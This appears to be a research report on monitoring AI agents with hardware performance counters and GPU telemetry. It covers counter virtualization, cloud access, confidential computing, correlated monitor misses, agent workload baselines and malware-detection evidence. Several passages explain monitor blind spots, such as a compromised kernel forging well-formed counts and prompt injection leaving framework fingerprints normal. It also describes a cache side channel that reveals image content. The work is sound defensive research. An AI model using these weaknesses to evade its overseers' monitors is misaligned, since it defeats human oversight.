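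In the third method, which AMD supports from Zen 5 onwards, the processor does part of the switching. This reduces the overhead of counting inside the guest, but the hypervisor still controls which events the guest can count. If the guest sets a counter to an event that KVM doesn't allow, KVM leaves the counter off. The restriction is justified because some events can leak information about other programs, but it means a monitor inside the guest has to distinguish events that didn't occur from events that KVM didn't count.

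KVM also has to correct some counts. When it carries out an instruction for the guest, the hardware doesn't attribute that instruction to the guest, so KVM adds it to the guest's total in software. The accuracy of a guest's hardware count therefore depends on the hypervisor, even when there is no attack.

### A separate processor with two routes for evidence

*From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) describes a design in which a separate processor checks the readings. The design is for edge devices, small computers that run AI models close to the sensors supplying the data. These models handle vision, audio and sensor readings, and are not language-model agents. The design is meant to diagnose faulty behavior in a device, since a drop in a model's confidence might come from a dirty camera, malicious software, a hardware fault or overheating.

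The prototype uses a chip with several kinds of processor. The main processors run Linux and the AI application. A smaller real-time processor acts as supervisor, and programmable circuits handle the sensors and speed up the AI model.

Evidence reaches the supervisor by two routes. Software on the main processors reads their performance counters, subtracts the previous totals, and writes the results to shared memory with a timestamp and a sequence number. It then signals the supervisor to collect them. A separate telemetry path carries measurements of sensor health, memory traffic, temperature, voltage and network conditions, with timestamps from a common hardware clock.

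The supervisor aligns the two streams in time. It checks for gaps in the sequence numbers and marks each measurement as valid only if it is recent enough and its source reports no fault. It never records a missing measurement as zero. An agent monitor should follow the same rule, because a gap might mean that someone had stopped the counter, and recording it as zero would make the machine look idle.

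A learned model then estimates the cause of the problem and proposes a response, such as switching sensors or resetting the AI circuits. Only the supervisor can send commands to the hardware, so an error in the model does not directly cause an action.

The performance counters are the weaker half of this design as a defence against an attacker. Software running under Linux on the main processors collects the counts and then sends them to the supervisor. An attacker who controlled the Linux kernel could send false counts with regular sequence numbers. The supervisor's checks would catch missing or stale records, but not well-formed false ones.

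Temperature and voltage readings from the other route could partly make up for this. If they suggest hard work while the counters show an idle processor, one of the sources is probably wrong. This comparison is an inference from the design, and Darvishi did not test it on agents. Temperature also changes too slowly to reveal a command that lasts a fraction of a second.

Darvishi does not trust the AI application but assumes that the supervisor, the clock, the validity marks and the record of device settings are intact. The design does not cover an attacker who controls all of these and can invent any telemetry. Darvishi says that determining the device's true state would then require a further secure hardware component.

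A radio receiver outside the machine, as in *ClawGuard*, avoids the shared-memory step altogether.

### What cloud customers can reach

Many agents run on rented virtual machines, where the customer doesn't control the hypervisor. The provider can read the counters from the hypervisor, but the customer can usually read them only from inside the guest, and often can't read them at all.

Google Cloud turns the performance monitoring unit off by default in virtual machines. Google Cloud's *PMU overview* describes three levels of access:

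| Level | Events available |
|---|---|
| Architectural | Instructions, cycles, branches, mispredicted branches, and use of the core's capacity |
| Standard | Everything above, plus other events inside the core, including second-level cache events |
| Enhanced | Everything above, plus events outside the core, including third-level cache events |

The lowest level is enough to check whether a command did roughly the expected amount of work, but it has no cache-miss event. Google Cloud's *Enable the PMU in Compute Engine instances* lists A4X, C4A, C4 and M4 as the supported machine families. Only C4 machines with 144 or 288 virtual processors and five M4 types offer the enhanced level. A developer running a coding agent is unlikely to rent a machine that large just to count third-level cache misses.

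An administrator turns the performance monitoring unit on through the cloud account, then restarts the machine. This setting is controlled from outside the guest, so root access inside the virtual machine does not by itself include permission to change it, although an agent that holds the account's credentials may have that permission. Once the unit is on, monitoring software inside the guest reads the counters through the guest's kernel, so the cloud setting does not protect the readings from an attacker who controls that kernel.

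Access on Amazon's cloud, AWS, is less clear. Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues write in *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* that AWS allows counters only on dedicated instances, whatever their size, and disables them on shared ones for security reasons. Intel instead says in its VTune profiler documentation that the available events depend largely on the instance's size, and singles out sizes that use whole processor sockets. The two accounts may describe different periods or sets of events. Anyone planning a monitor on AWS would have to test the exact machine type.

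Daneshmand and colleagues wanted to detect attacks on shared caches without access to hardware counters, so their system times its own memory accesses from inside the customer's program. An agent monitor that used this method would lose the instruction count, which is the most useful counter reading.

A customer can also rent a whole physical machine. Intel says that Google's C3 bare-metal machines give full access to the counters. The customer could then install a hypervisor, run the agent in a guest and put the monitor outside the guest. The same setup should work on a developer's own computer. In both cases, whoever runs the machine gets the hypervisor's position in the table above but also has to maintain the hypervisor.

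### When the guest hides its counts from the host

Confidential computing, which protects a virtual machine from the company or administrator that runs the hardware, complicates this arrangement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the designers treat the hypervisor as an adversary. The hypervisor can still pause the guest, choose which physical memory it uses and control its devices, but the hardware stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory and registers or changing its data unnoticed.

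For years this protection did not cover the performance counters. AMD's *Performance Counter Side Channel* (2024) says that none of its three versions, SEV, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, protected them. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and a Fraunhofer institute had shown that a malicious hypervisor could monitor the counts and potentially recover data from the guest. This was a weakness for customers with secrets, but it was also the only reason that checking an agent from the host could work.

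AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) says that counter virtualization on Zen 5 processors now addresses the leak, and Shukla and Das show the host being blocked from reading a confidential guest's counts. At the time of their talk, Linux developers had accepted the mediated method, but the patches for AMD's new hardware support had only been proposed. A host monitor that works on a confidential guest today may therefore stop working after an upgrade.

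Coarser signals may still be available to the host. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* describes how a malicious hypervisor can attack SEV-SNP guests using the processor's monitoring of cache use and memory bandwidth. AMD considers these attacks outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. A host monitor might use the same measurements to detect whether a guest was busy, though they would be a poor substitute for instruction counts.

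Intel's version, TDX, puts a protected software module between the hypervisor and the guest. Intel says this module helps prevent the hypervisor from intercepting the guest's access to its performance counters. A monitor inside the guest is then less exposed to tampering by the host, but no safer from an attacker who controls the guest's own kernel.

If a virtual machine hides its counts from the host, the host can't use them to check the agent. A hospital that runs an agent on patient records may want to keep the cloud provider out of the guest. If it also worries that the agent could take over the guest, it needs a check from outside, which may have to come from the provider. The hospital could read the counters inside the guest and deny root access to the agent's commands, but this check would fail if the agent got root anyway. Or it could give up some confidentiality and let the provider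 read the counts.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases, and an alert from either one starts an investigation. A harmful case escapes investigation only if both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 1% of harmful cases (10% of 10%).

Monitors that share a weakness do worse. For two monitors with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation *r* between their misses, the formula is:

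share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, so the pair misses 5.5% of cases.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Of 100 cases the log check misses, the counter check also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32 or 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The last column shows the benefit of adding counters to a log check. When the correlation is 0.5, a counter monitor that catches 90% of all harmful cases catches only 45% of those the log check missed. Testing each monitor separately doesn't reveal this, so the owner has to run both on the same harmful cases and count the cases both miss.

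A fairly rare shared failure can produce a correlation of about 0.5 between two monitors' misses. Suppose the attacker controls the kernel in 5% of harmful cases, and both monitors rely on the kernel and miss all of those cases. In the other 95%, their errors are independent, and each monitor misses just enough to bring its overall miss rate to 10%. About 5.3% of harmful cases are then missed by both monitors, almost all because of their shared dependence on the kernel, and the correlation is about 0.47.

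Monitors can make the same error even when nobody attacks them. If the harness's log and the counter reader both follow only the processes that the harness starts, both will miss a job that the system's scheduler starts. If both use the same faulty clock, their records may agree on when a command ran and both be wrong. If a command sends its work to another computer, every monitor on the host will record little of that work.

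Letting either monitor raise an alert also means that false alerts from both add up. An owner might prefer to investigate only when the two agree. If their errors were independent, that rule would miss 19% of harmful cases, almost twice as many as one monitor alone. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the figure to 14.5%, so correlated errors help under this rule, although they hurt when either monitor can raise an alert.

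All these figures are averages over some set of cases. An attacker who knows how the monitors work will look for cases that both miss, so the average is a poor measure of the risk. This is the main reason to prefer a reader whose dependencies differ from the other monitor's over a more accurate reader that shares them. A hypervisor's rough total for the whole guest could add more to a kernel log than precise per-process counts from the same kernel would.

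## What does an agent's work look like in hardware telemetry?

A monitor needs a baseline of normal activity to detect unusual activity. For the forty-second test run, that baseline is roughly how many instructions the tests normally complete and how much that number varies. Several teams measured agents' hardware use in 2026, mostly to make agents faster or cheaper to run. Their work shows fairly well when an agent keeps its host busy and with how many processes, but it covers the processor's own event counts much less.

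### Ten frameworks on the same coding tasks

The most detailed comparison is AgentLens, Hong's study of ten frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks. A framework is a ready-made package for building agents, and it supplies most of the harness. The ten included LangGraph, AutoGen, CAMEL, MetaGPT and SWE-agent, and all used a remote DeepSeek model. Each run had its own container, a restricted environment whose processes the kernel can measure as a group.

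Hong recorded four layers of data, because each has a blind spot that another can cover.

| Layer | What Hong recorded | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Framework events | Requests to the model, tool calls, handovers between agents | What the work costs the host |
| Container totals | Memory, processor time, disk activity, number of processes | Processes that start and finish between two samples |
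| Kernel tracing | Each program launch | How efficiently the processor ran the program |
| Performance counts | Instructions, cycles, cache misses, page faults, context switches, moves between cores | What the activity was for |

All four layers shared a clock, so Hong could line up a tool call with the processes it launched and the memory they used.

### Long waits and short bursts

In every framework, waiting for the model took more time than running tools. The share of time spent waiting was smallest in Agno and largest in Swarm. SWE-agent and AutoGen did much of their tool work early, while they were searching the code. CAMEL's tool work peaked near the beginning and the end, and Agno and Swarm spread theirs fairly evenly.

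Once a tool starts, the processor is usually busy. For each tool call, Hong divided processor time by elapsed time. A result of 1 means the call kept one core busy throughout. The median was 1.41 in CAMEL, 1.34 in MetaGPT and 1.01 in LangGraph, but only 0.68 in CrewAI.

Memory use, by contrast, builds up over a run and stays high while the agent waits for the model, because the framework keeps the conversation, earlier tool output and its own plans in memory. A monitor that tracked only memory could barely distinguish a working agent from a waiting one.

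Many of the bursts are very short. The median call lasted 2.9 milliseconds for grep, a text search tool, 40.7 milliseconds for Python, and 4.2 seconds for pip, which installs Python packages. A grep call is too short for a monitor that rotates many events through a few counters. It also uses too little computation to stand out from the host's other activity, so a missing or extra file search would probably go unnoticed.

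These proportions come from coding tasks. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of task on a cloud machine, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the remote model. They found that the division of time depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Share of time running local tools | Largest part of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a local document collection | 62% | Searching the collection |
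| Web search | 10.5% | Waiting for web services (49%) |
| Coding | 39% | Waiting for the model |

*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) also found that agents spent most of their time running the model. Tools took up a noticeable share of the time on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

Web search is the least promising of the three for a counter monitor. The agent may run for a minute and add almost nothing to the host's counters, and a session that visited a harmful site could look the same as one that visited a harmless site. Local document search gives a stronger signal, but in Choi and colleagues' setup, one container handled document searches for several requests at once, whereas each coding request had its own container. Counts from the shared container would mix several agents' work, and if one process served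 them all, even careful handling of context switches would not separate them.

### The framework leaves a larger mark than the task

Hong asked how much of the variance between runs (the average squared distance from the mean) came from the framework and how much from the task. If the framework explained all the variance in peak memory, every MetaGPT run would have the same peak, whatever the task.

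The framework explained 52.95% of the variance in peak memory, and task content explained 4.22%. (Hong elsewhere gives the framework's share as 50%.) The framework's lead was smaller on the other measures.

| Measure, over a whole run | Framework | Task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| Number of processes launched | 31% | 6% | 63% |
| Processor time | 23% | 8% | 69% |
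| Running time | 25% | 20% | 55% |

The task shares for processes and processor time are what remains after subtracting the two figures Hong reports. The last column covers all other variation between runs, such as different commands or a series of failed attempts.

None of these four measures is a hardware event count. Processor time is the closest, but it also has the most unexplained variation. Framework and task together leave 69% of its variance unexplained. Typical spread is the square root of variance, so knowing both would narrow the expected range of processor time by only about 17% (√0.69 ≈ 0.83). The same calculation gives about 34% for peak memory. A check on whole-run totals would therefore have to allow a very wide range, and I/O-heavy or light work could go undetected within it.

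The small share for tasks also depends on which tasks Hong chose. All 11 were software repairs, matched on purpose to make differences between frameworks stand out. If half had been web searches, the tasks' share would surely have been larger, given what Choi and colleagues found. The safer conclusion is that it is hard to tell similar coding tasks apart using a run's totals.

Much of the difference between frameworks comes from how they carry out a tool call. Some do the work inside a process that is already running, while others launch many small programs. On the same tasks, the median number of program launches per tool call ranged 39-fold, from 3.0 in CAMEL to 117.2 in MetaGPT, with AutoGen at 10.7 and SWE-agent at 51.6.

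The exact ratio may not be reliable. Hong also reports a median of about 308 launched processes and 118 errors per MetaGPT run. At 117 launches per call, 308 processes would cover fewer than three calls, which is hard to reconcile with 118 errors. The figures may measure different things or come from different sets of runs. A large gap between frameworks still seems likely, because they also used very different commands. Python made up 55% of tool calls in Smolagents, while SWE-agent relied mostly on small search and file-reading tools.

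The same command can take much longer in one agent framework than in another. The median Python call took about 30 milliseconds in MetaGPT and 333 milliseconds in LangGraph, so a monitor calibrated on Python calls in one framework would raise false alarms on the other.

Hong used these differences to manage memory. The system first builds a "fingerprint" of each framework from past runs, recording features such as whether it launches many processes and whether its memory keeps growing. A controller then gives more memory to agents that are running tools and takes some back from those waiting for the model. In replays of recorded runs where two agents needed more memory than was available, a protected agent's delays were less than half as long as with fixed budgets. However, the framework was always known, and Hong did not test whether a fingerprint could identify an unknown one.

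### What the counters themselves recorded

Hong collected counts of instructions, cycles and cache misses for AgentLens but did not report them. The low-level results AgentLens does report are page faults, context switches and the share of processor time spent in the kernel. MetaGPT tool calls had a median of 6,420 page faults and about 181 context switches. These are software measurements, so AgentLens offers almost no direct evidence about hardware events.

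During tool execution, MetaGPT spent 76.2% of its processor time in the kernel, and SWE-agent spent 47.9%. An unprivileged monitor at Linux's default setting cannot count kernel activity, so it would miss about three-quarters of MetaGPT's processor time, mostly the work of launching many small programs.

*SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports hardware counts for agents. The paper is mainly about a new edition of a standard set of processor benchmarks and whether it resembles modern workloads. The researchers used Linux's perf to collect 19 measures on nine machines with Intel, AMD, Ampere and Nvidia processors. Two of their test programs were agents, one for coding and one for web questions, each run on two sets of problems. They left out the model's own computation.

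The agents averaged 4.02 instruction-cache misses per thousand instructions, compared with 2.26 for the new benchmark's ordinary integer programs and 17.41 for large data-centre services. The instruction cache holds a program's code, so misses there suggest that the processor kept moving between many pieces of code. The agents had the fewest data misses of any group in the comparison, at 1.52 per thousand instructions in the first-level cache and 0.50 in the second. Li and colleagues describe this as the profile of Python code that sends and receives web requests.

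They then grouped all the programs by overall similarity. The agents landed among ordinary software, close to the Python interpreter, two network simulators and a program that simulates processors. This similarity helps anyone choosing a benchmark but makes monitoring harder, because whole-run averages like these would not reliably separate an agent from any other Python program, let alone an honest agent from a hijacked one.

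Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, made up 26.48% of instructions in a group of machine-learning programs that included an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but almost none of the agents' instructions. If an agent quietly started a language model on the host's processor, the change should therefore be easy to detect in the counts. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues compared separate programs and did not try to detect one running alongside another.

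### Why running time is a weak guide

Running time is the easiest thing to compare because a log usually records how long a command took, but it is a loose measure of work. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 39 Terminal-Bench tasks on a desktop Intel processor at several clock speeds. They replayed a local model's prerecorded replies with a simulated delay, then subtracted that delay from the results.

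Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made a single agent's tasks only 1.154 times faster. Suppose a share *s* of the time shrinks in proportion to clock speed and the rest stays the same. Then:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − *s*) + *s* × 2.5 ÷ 5.5

The left side is 1 ÷ 1.154, or 0.867, so *s* is about 0.24. On this simple model, only about a quarter of the time depended on core speed. Slow memory does not seem to explain the rest, because speeding up the shared cache and the links between cores also made little difference.

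This appears to conflict with Hong's finding that tool calls usually keep a core busy. The two studies used different tasks and harnesses, and Adiletta and colleagues counted everything except the simulated model delay, including any time a harness spent waiting for a terminal. That waiting time is probably the main reason the results differ, but neither study tested this.

Instruction counts should vary less than run time between machines with different clock speeds. On a machine with a faster clock, the test suite may finish in 35 seconds instead of 40, but it still executes about 180 billion instructions. A monitor set to expect about that many instructions would accept both runs.

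Agents running on the same machine also slow each other down. Adiletta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which eight Codex agents ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had 16 cores of its own.

### What a baseline would have to include

No study here built a baseline for security, so what follows is inferred from the workload measurements.

Each version of each framework needs its own baseline. Hong's results show how much the framework matters. The version should matter too, because an update can change how the framework runs a tool without changing anything the user sees. If a new release started each Python call in a fresh process, normal counts would jump. The owner would have to measure the baseline again after every update, and coding agents update often.

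Baselines should work better for individual commands than for whole runs. An agent may solve the same problem with ten commands one day and forty the next, which probably accounts for much of the unexplained variation in Hong's table. A command that runs the project's test suite does roughly the same work each time until somebody changes the code or the tests.

Instructions and branches are the best events to start with. *HPCCFA* (2026), which proposes a way to check that a program follows an approved path, relies on these two counts repeating when the same code runs again, while cache hits and misses can vary. Das and colleagues' page-fault results show that the counts don't always repeat exactly, but a monitor for forty-second commands doesn't require exact repetition.

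Replaying recorded sessions could help to set the limits. Choi and colleagues and Adiletta and colleagues both recorded a model's replies and played them back, so that every run requested the same commands. An owner could replay one session fifty times to measure how much the counts vary when the agent's choices stay the same, then run live sessions to measure how much variation those choices add. If the counts already vary widely between replays, the monitor will be of little use on that host.

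Such a baseline may reveal the framework better than the task. It might show that an unapproved harness is running where the approved one should be, which would be useful to a company that allows only certain tools. It would be much worse at showing that the approved harness has moved from fixing a bug to copying customer records. Prompt injection leaves the framework in place, so the fingerprint would stay normal throughout the attack. (*ClawGuard* attempts the finer task of recognising an agent's skills, using radio emissions instead of counters.)

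Failed and successful commands can also use similar amounts of processor time. In Hong's measurements, a failed pip call used about 0.8 seconds and a successful one about 1.0. Failed runs of pytest, a common tool for testing Python code, used about as much processor time as successful ones. A counter could therefore support an agent's claim that it ran the tests, but not that they passed.

### What counters reveal about a local model's input

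When the model runs on the host, its computation also appears in the host's counters. This gives a monitor more data, but it can also expose private information. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) tested how much an ordinary program could learn about the images a user gives to a vision-language model (one that accepts both pictures and text) running on the same computer. People often run such a model locally because they don't want to send their pictures to anyone else.

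The first leak comes from the way newer models prepare an image. Older ones resized every picture to the same square. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL cut it into a grid that fits its shape and add one reduced copy of the whole picture:

number of pieces = rows × columns + 1

A portrait image on a grid of two pieces therefore produces three pieces in all, and a square image on a two-by-two grid produces five. On an Intel desktop processor, portrait images took about 48 seconds and square ones about 110, with no overlap between the two groups. A program can detect this difference by measuring how long the processor stays busy, without using performance counters.

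The second leak does need counters. Hadad and Guri compared images of identical size and found that running times differed by less than 3%, but the number of last-level cache misses still depended on the images' content.

| Type of image, all the same size | Average time | Last-level cache misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 107.4 seconds | 16.9 billion |
| Text document | 107.6 seconds | 17.6 billion |
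| Imitation natural scene | 109.0 seconds | 17.8 billion |
| Imitation X-ray | 110.5 seconds | 17.9 billion |

The readings suggest that the model has to keep more data in use when an image contains a lot of structure. The differences are small and individual runs overlap, so a single reading can easily mislead.

In the main test, a very simple classifier used time and cache misses to sort images into four types: medical reports and X-rays in portrait format, and encrypted data and technical drawings in square format. It was right 84% of the time. This slightly overstates what cache misses contributed, because time alone always gave the correct shape, and guessing between the two types with that shape would have been right about half the time. Adding cache misses therefore raised accuracy from about 50% to 84%. The classifier identified 93% of the X-rays but only 67% of the technical drawings.

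All the images were synthetic, and each type had a fixed shape, which makes the problem easier than sorting a real hospital's files. The cache signal also depends on the hardware. On an AMD processor with a 64-megabyte last-level cache (the Intel one had 30 megabytes), noise and X-rays both produced 4.6 billion misses. Square images still took about 1.6 times as long as portrait ones. Background work on two other cores did not remove the cache signal on the Intel machine.

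Hadad and Guri argue that an unprivileged program can often read the necessary counters, because many Linux systems use a permission setting of 2 or lower. But they collected their data with the setting at −1, which removes the restrictions, so the attack may be harder on a machine with default settings than their results suggest.

An agent monitor's counter log is therefore sensitive itself. If a clinic recorded cache misses every few milliseconds to check that an agent wasn't misusing its computer, anyone who obtained the log could learn something about which patients' scans the model had processed. Recording less often would help only partly, since even a single total for the whole job shows how long it took and how many cache misses it caused.

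Some of the defences would also interfere with the monitor. Padding every image to the largest grid hides the shape but makes portrait images take 126% longer. Adding random memory traffic would blur the cache readings for both an attacker and the monitor. Letting only the monitor read the counters is better. The monitor can then store only instruction and cycle totals for each tool call and delete everything finer. It would lose little, because cache misses were not its most reliable signal.

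### Testing whether a GPU is busy

Most large models run on GPUs or similar accelerators. GPUs have their own counters, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them. The paper proposes a method designed for an outside party, such as a regulator, that can trust neither the host nor the GPU. The outside party gives the GPU a task and times the answer.

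The memory test has four steps:

1. The checker fills a large block of the GPU's own memory with random data.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends the GPU some fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU combines these numbers with the stored data in a calculation that has to read from unpredictable places in the block, and returns a short result.
4. The checker confirms that the result is correct and that it arrived in time.

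If another program has needed the space, part of the block will have moved to the host's main memory. The GPU then has to fetch it over a much slower link:

extra delay ≈ amount of data fetched ÷ speed of the link

The random wait stops the operator from moving the block out and restoring it just before each test.

Monfared and colleagues ran 550 such measurements on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, with a 60-gigabyte block. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host's memory, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. They then ran language models alongside the test. Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was too large to fit beside the block, so it pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory and caused a visible delay.

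They also tried three kinds of puzzle that the GPU solves repeatedly. The first is a search for an input with a rare property, and many GPU threads can share the work. The second is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The third multiplies large matrices, using the same specialised circuits as most AI models. The checker sets a minimum solving rate and compares the average solving time with the inverse of that rate. For example, a minimum of 0.5 solutions per second gives a limit of two seconds per solution.

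Other work on the GPU slows the puzzles down. On an Nvidia T4, a small language model that used about two gigabytes of memory delayed the search puzzle somewhat, and one that used about nine gigabytes delayed it more. The matrix puzzle was affected most by programs that used the specialised circuits. Because the puzzles run continuously, they raise power use and slow the GPU's legitimate work. The memory test has almost no effect on speed or power, but it permanently occupies a large part of the GPU's memory.

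Monfared and colleagues did not set an alert threshold or report false-positive or false-negative rates. They say their tests do not prove that a GPU ran a particular computation correctly.

The tests also can't identify what is running. A slow answer shows that something else needed the memory or the circuits. That could be a 72-billion-parameter model, a physics simulation or a film studio's rendering job. A fast answer doesn't show that the GPU was otherwise idle, since a small model can fit beside the block. One addition to the method uses tiny rounding differences to recognise the type of GPU that answered, but it doesn't identify the workload.

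An agent's actions are even harder to identify from hardware telemetry. If the checker could confirm that a GPU was running the approved model, that still would not show what the agent was doing, because the model uses the same circuits whether its next reply contains a command for the harness to run the tests or to delete them.

### Can telemetry tell accelerator workloads apart?

A less ambitious aim is to recognise the general kind of work. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a set of performance tests for models that serve agents, suggests that some kinds differ enough to tell apart. It compares them by operational intensity, the number of calculations an accelerator performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

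On an H100, memory speed limits work that does fewer than 295 calculations per byte moved to or from memory, and beyond that the limit is calculation speed.

| Workload on an H100 | Peak calculations per byte | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 181 | Memory |
| Agent operating a computer's screen | 886 | Calculation |
| Agent working in a terminal | 1,809 | Calculation |
| Coding agent | 2,409 | Calculation |

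Coding agents and chat differ by a factor of 13. This is probably because coding agents send very long prompts, which an accelerator can process in large batches, while chat spends more of its time generating replies one token at a time.

*AgentPerfBench* calculated these values from the models' designs and the lengths of prompts and replies, rather than measuring them on a GPU. They show that a difference should exist, but not that a monitor can detect it. The peak for coding agents also assumes 80 requests at once. A provider that served a few coding requests among thousands of chats on the same GPU would measure a mix of both workloads. The customer whose agent sent the coding requests would normally have no access to that measurement.

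## Can counters tell harmful programs from ordinary ones?

Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to detect malware with performance counters. Their experiments are the best available evidence on whether event counts can separate harmful from harmless activity. In several experiments, they reported accuracy above 90%, but such figures depend heavily on which ordinary programs they chose and how closely the test programs resembled the training programs.

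### Two ways to build a detector

Most of these detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of malware and ordinary software. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Sampling: run each program and read a few counters at regular intervals, such as every 10 milliseconds or every 512,000 instructions.
2. Features: turn each run into a list of numbers of fixed length. One common method is a histogram, which sorts the readings for an event into ranges and records how many fall in each. Six events with 32 ranges each give 192 numbers per run.
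3. Training: give the lists and their labels to a learning algorithm, which searches for a rule that separates the two groups. A decision tree, for example, might learn that runs with many mispredicted branches and few memory writes are usually malware. A random forest combines many such trees.
4. Decision: apply the rule to a program that has no label. The result is a score, and the detector raises an alert if the score passes a chosen limit. A lower limit catches more malware but also flags more ordinary programs.

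An anomaly detector uses the same kind of readings but learns only from normal activity. It learns the range of readings a program usually produces and flags anything outside that range. It needs no examples of malware, so it might catch an attack nobody has seen before. But it also tends to flag harmless activity that was missing from its training data, such as a browser playing a new kind of video.

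### Early results on phone malware

Demme, Maycock and colleagues say in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (2013) that they were the first to use performance counters to detect malware by its behaviour. They collected 503 malware programs, nearly all for Android phones, and 210 ordinary programs. A kernel module read six counters every 25,000 clock cycles on a test board with a phone processor.

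The researchers expected variants of a malware family to produce similar counts. For example, a program that secretly records a phone's location has to do much the same work however its author rearranges the code. So when a family had several variants, they trained classifiers on some and tested them on the others. They also used different ordinary apps for training and testing. Judging each reading by itself produced too many false alerts, so the classifiers combined all the readings from a thread, which is one strand of execution within a program.

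Demme and colleagues report nearly 90% accuracy with 3% false positives for some of the phone malware. With a false-positive rate of up to 10%, their results by family add up to a detection rate of 93% across the malware threads in the test. But one family, AnserverBot, supplied 83% of those threads and was unusually easy to detect. Without it, the detection rate falls to 77%. A single Android network service also made up most of the ordinary software, and the classifiers did worse when the researchers left it out.

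Detection also varied widely between families. The classifier flagged every thread in seven families, but six of those had only one variant, so their training and test data came from separate runs of the same program. DogWars also had only one variant, yet the classifier flagged just two of its eight threads.

The labels may have made the classifier look less accurate than it was. Much phone malware is a legitimate app with harmful code added, and the researchers labelled the whole app as malware. Some of the threads that the classifier failed to flag may have been doing nothing harmful.

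Demme and colleagues proposed running a future detector on an isolated processor core beneath the operating system, where a compromised kernel couldn't turn it off. That would keep the readings out of the monitored system's control, as an independent check requires. In their experiment, however, they read the counters through the kernel.

### Learning only from normal behaviour

In *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014) built anomaly detectors for Internet Explorer 8 and Adobe Reader 9, two programs that attackers often targeted at the time. To sample normal behaviour, they browsed popular websites and opened PDF files from a random collection of 800. They recorded counts of four types of hardware event every 512,000 instructions inside a virtual machine.

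Tang and colleagues' attacks had three stages. The first was a short stretch of return-oriented programming, which reused fragments of the attacked program's own code to switch off a memory protection. The second was a small piece of code that downloaded the third, a larger program such as a backdoor. Counts during an attack overlapped heavily with normal ones, so the researchers rescaled the counts to enlarge small differences. They also tried judging four consecutive readings together.

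Each score in the table is the chance that the detector rates a reading taken during an attack as more abnormal than a normal reading. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four events were memory reads, memory writes, mispredicted returns, and calls to addresses computed at run time.

| Stage of the attack | Internet Explorer, one reading | Internet Explorer, four readings | Adobe Reader, one reading | Adobe Reader, four readings |
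|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused code fragments | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.86 | Not tested |
| Small downloader | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Final program | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The downloader was the easiest stage to detect because its counts differed most from those of the program's normal work. The reused fragments were hard to detect in the browser because they ran only 2,182 instructions on average, about 0.4% of the instructions in a single reading, and normal activity made up the rest. Detection was mostly better in Reader. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because its inputs vary less than a browser's.

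For Internet Explorer, the detector reportedly caught all the attack readings with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. That rate is low for a single judgement, but a core completing two billion instructions a second would produce nearly 1,000 groups of four readings every second, and about ten of those groups would trigger false alerts.

Two features of the experiment probably helped the detector. Tang and colleagues used recordings of the attacks to choose which events to count, and nobody has such recordings for an unknown attack. They also ran the analysis on a separate virtual machine. When they ran it on the same virtual machine as the browser, the score for the downloader fell from 0.995 to 0.918, possibly because running the detector there disturbed the counts. An attacker who knows how one of these detectors works may also be able to make harmful activity look more normal.

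### When test programs also appear in the training data

A classifier can do well in a test by recognising programs it has already seen. Suppose researchers run each program 32 times, shuffle all the runs together, and use 90% for training and 10% for testing. On average, about 29 runs of each program go into training and three into the test. The classifier only has to match those three to the other 29, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new program. The sound method is to pick 10% of the programs for testing and keep all their runs out of training.

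Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) at Boston University compared the two methods in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, which revisits an experiment they first published in 2018. They ran 962 malware programs and 962 ordinary ones, 32 times each, on physical Windows 7 machines and recorded six events. The table gives the F-measure, which Das and colleagues also used.

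| Classifier | Runs shuffled, one test | Programs kept apart, one test | Runs shuffled, average of repeated tests | Programs kept apart, average of repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

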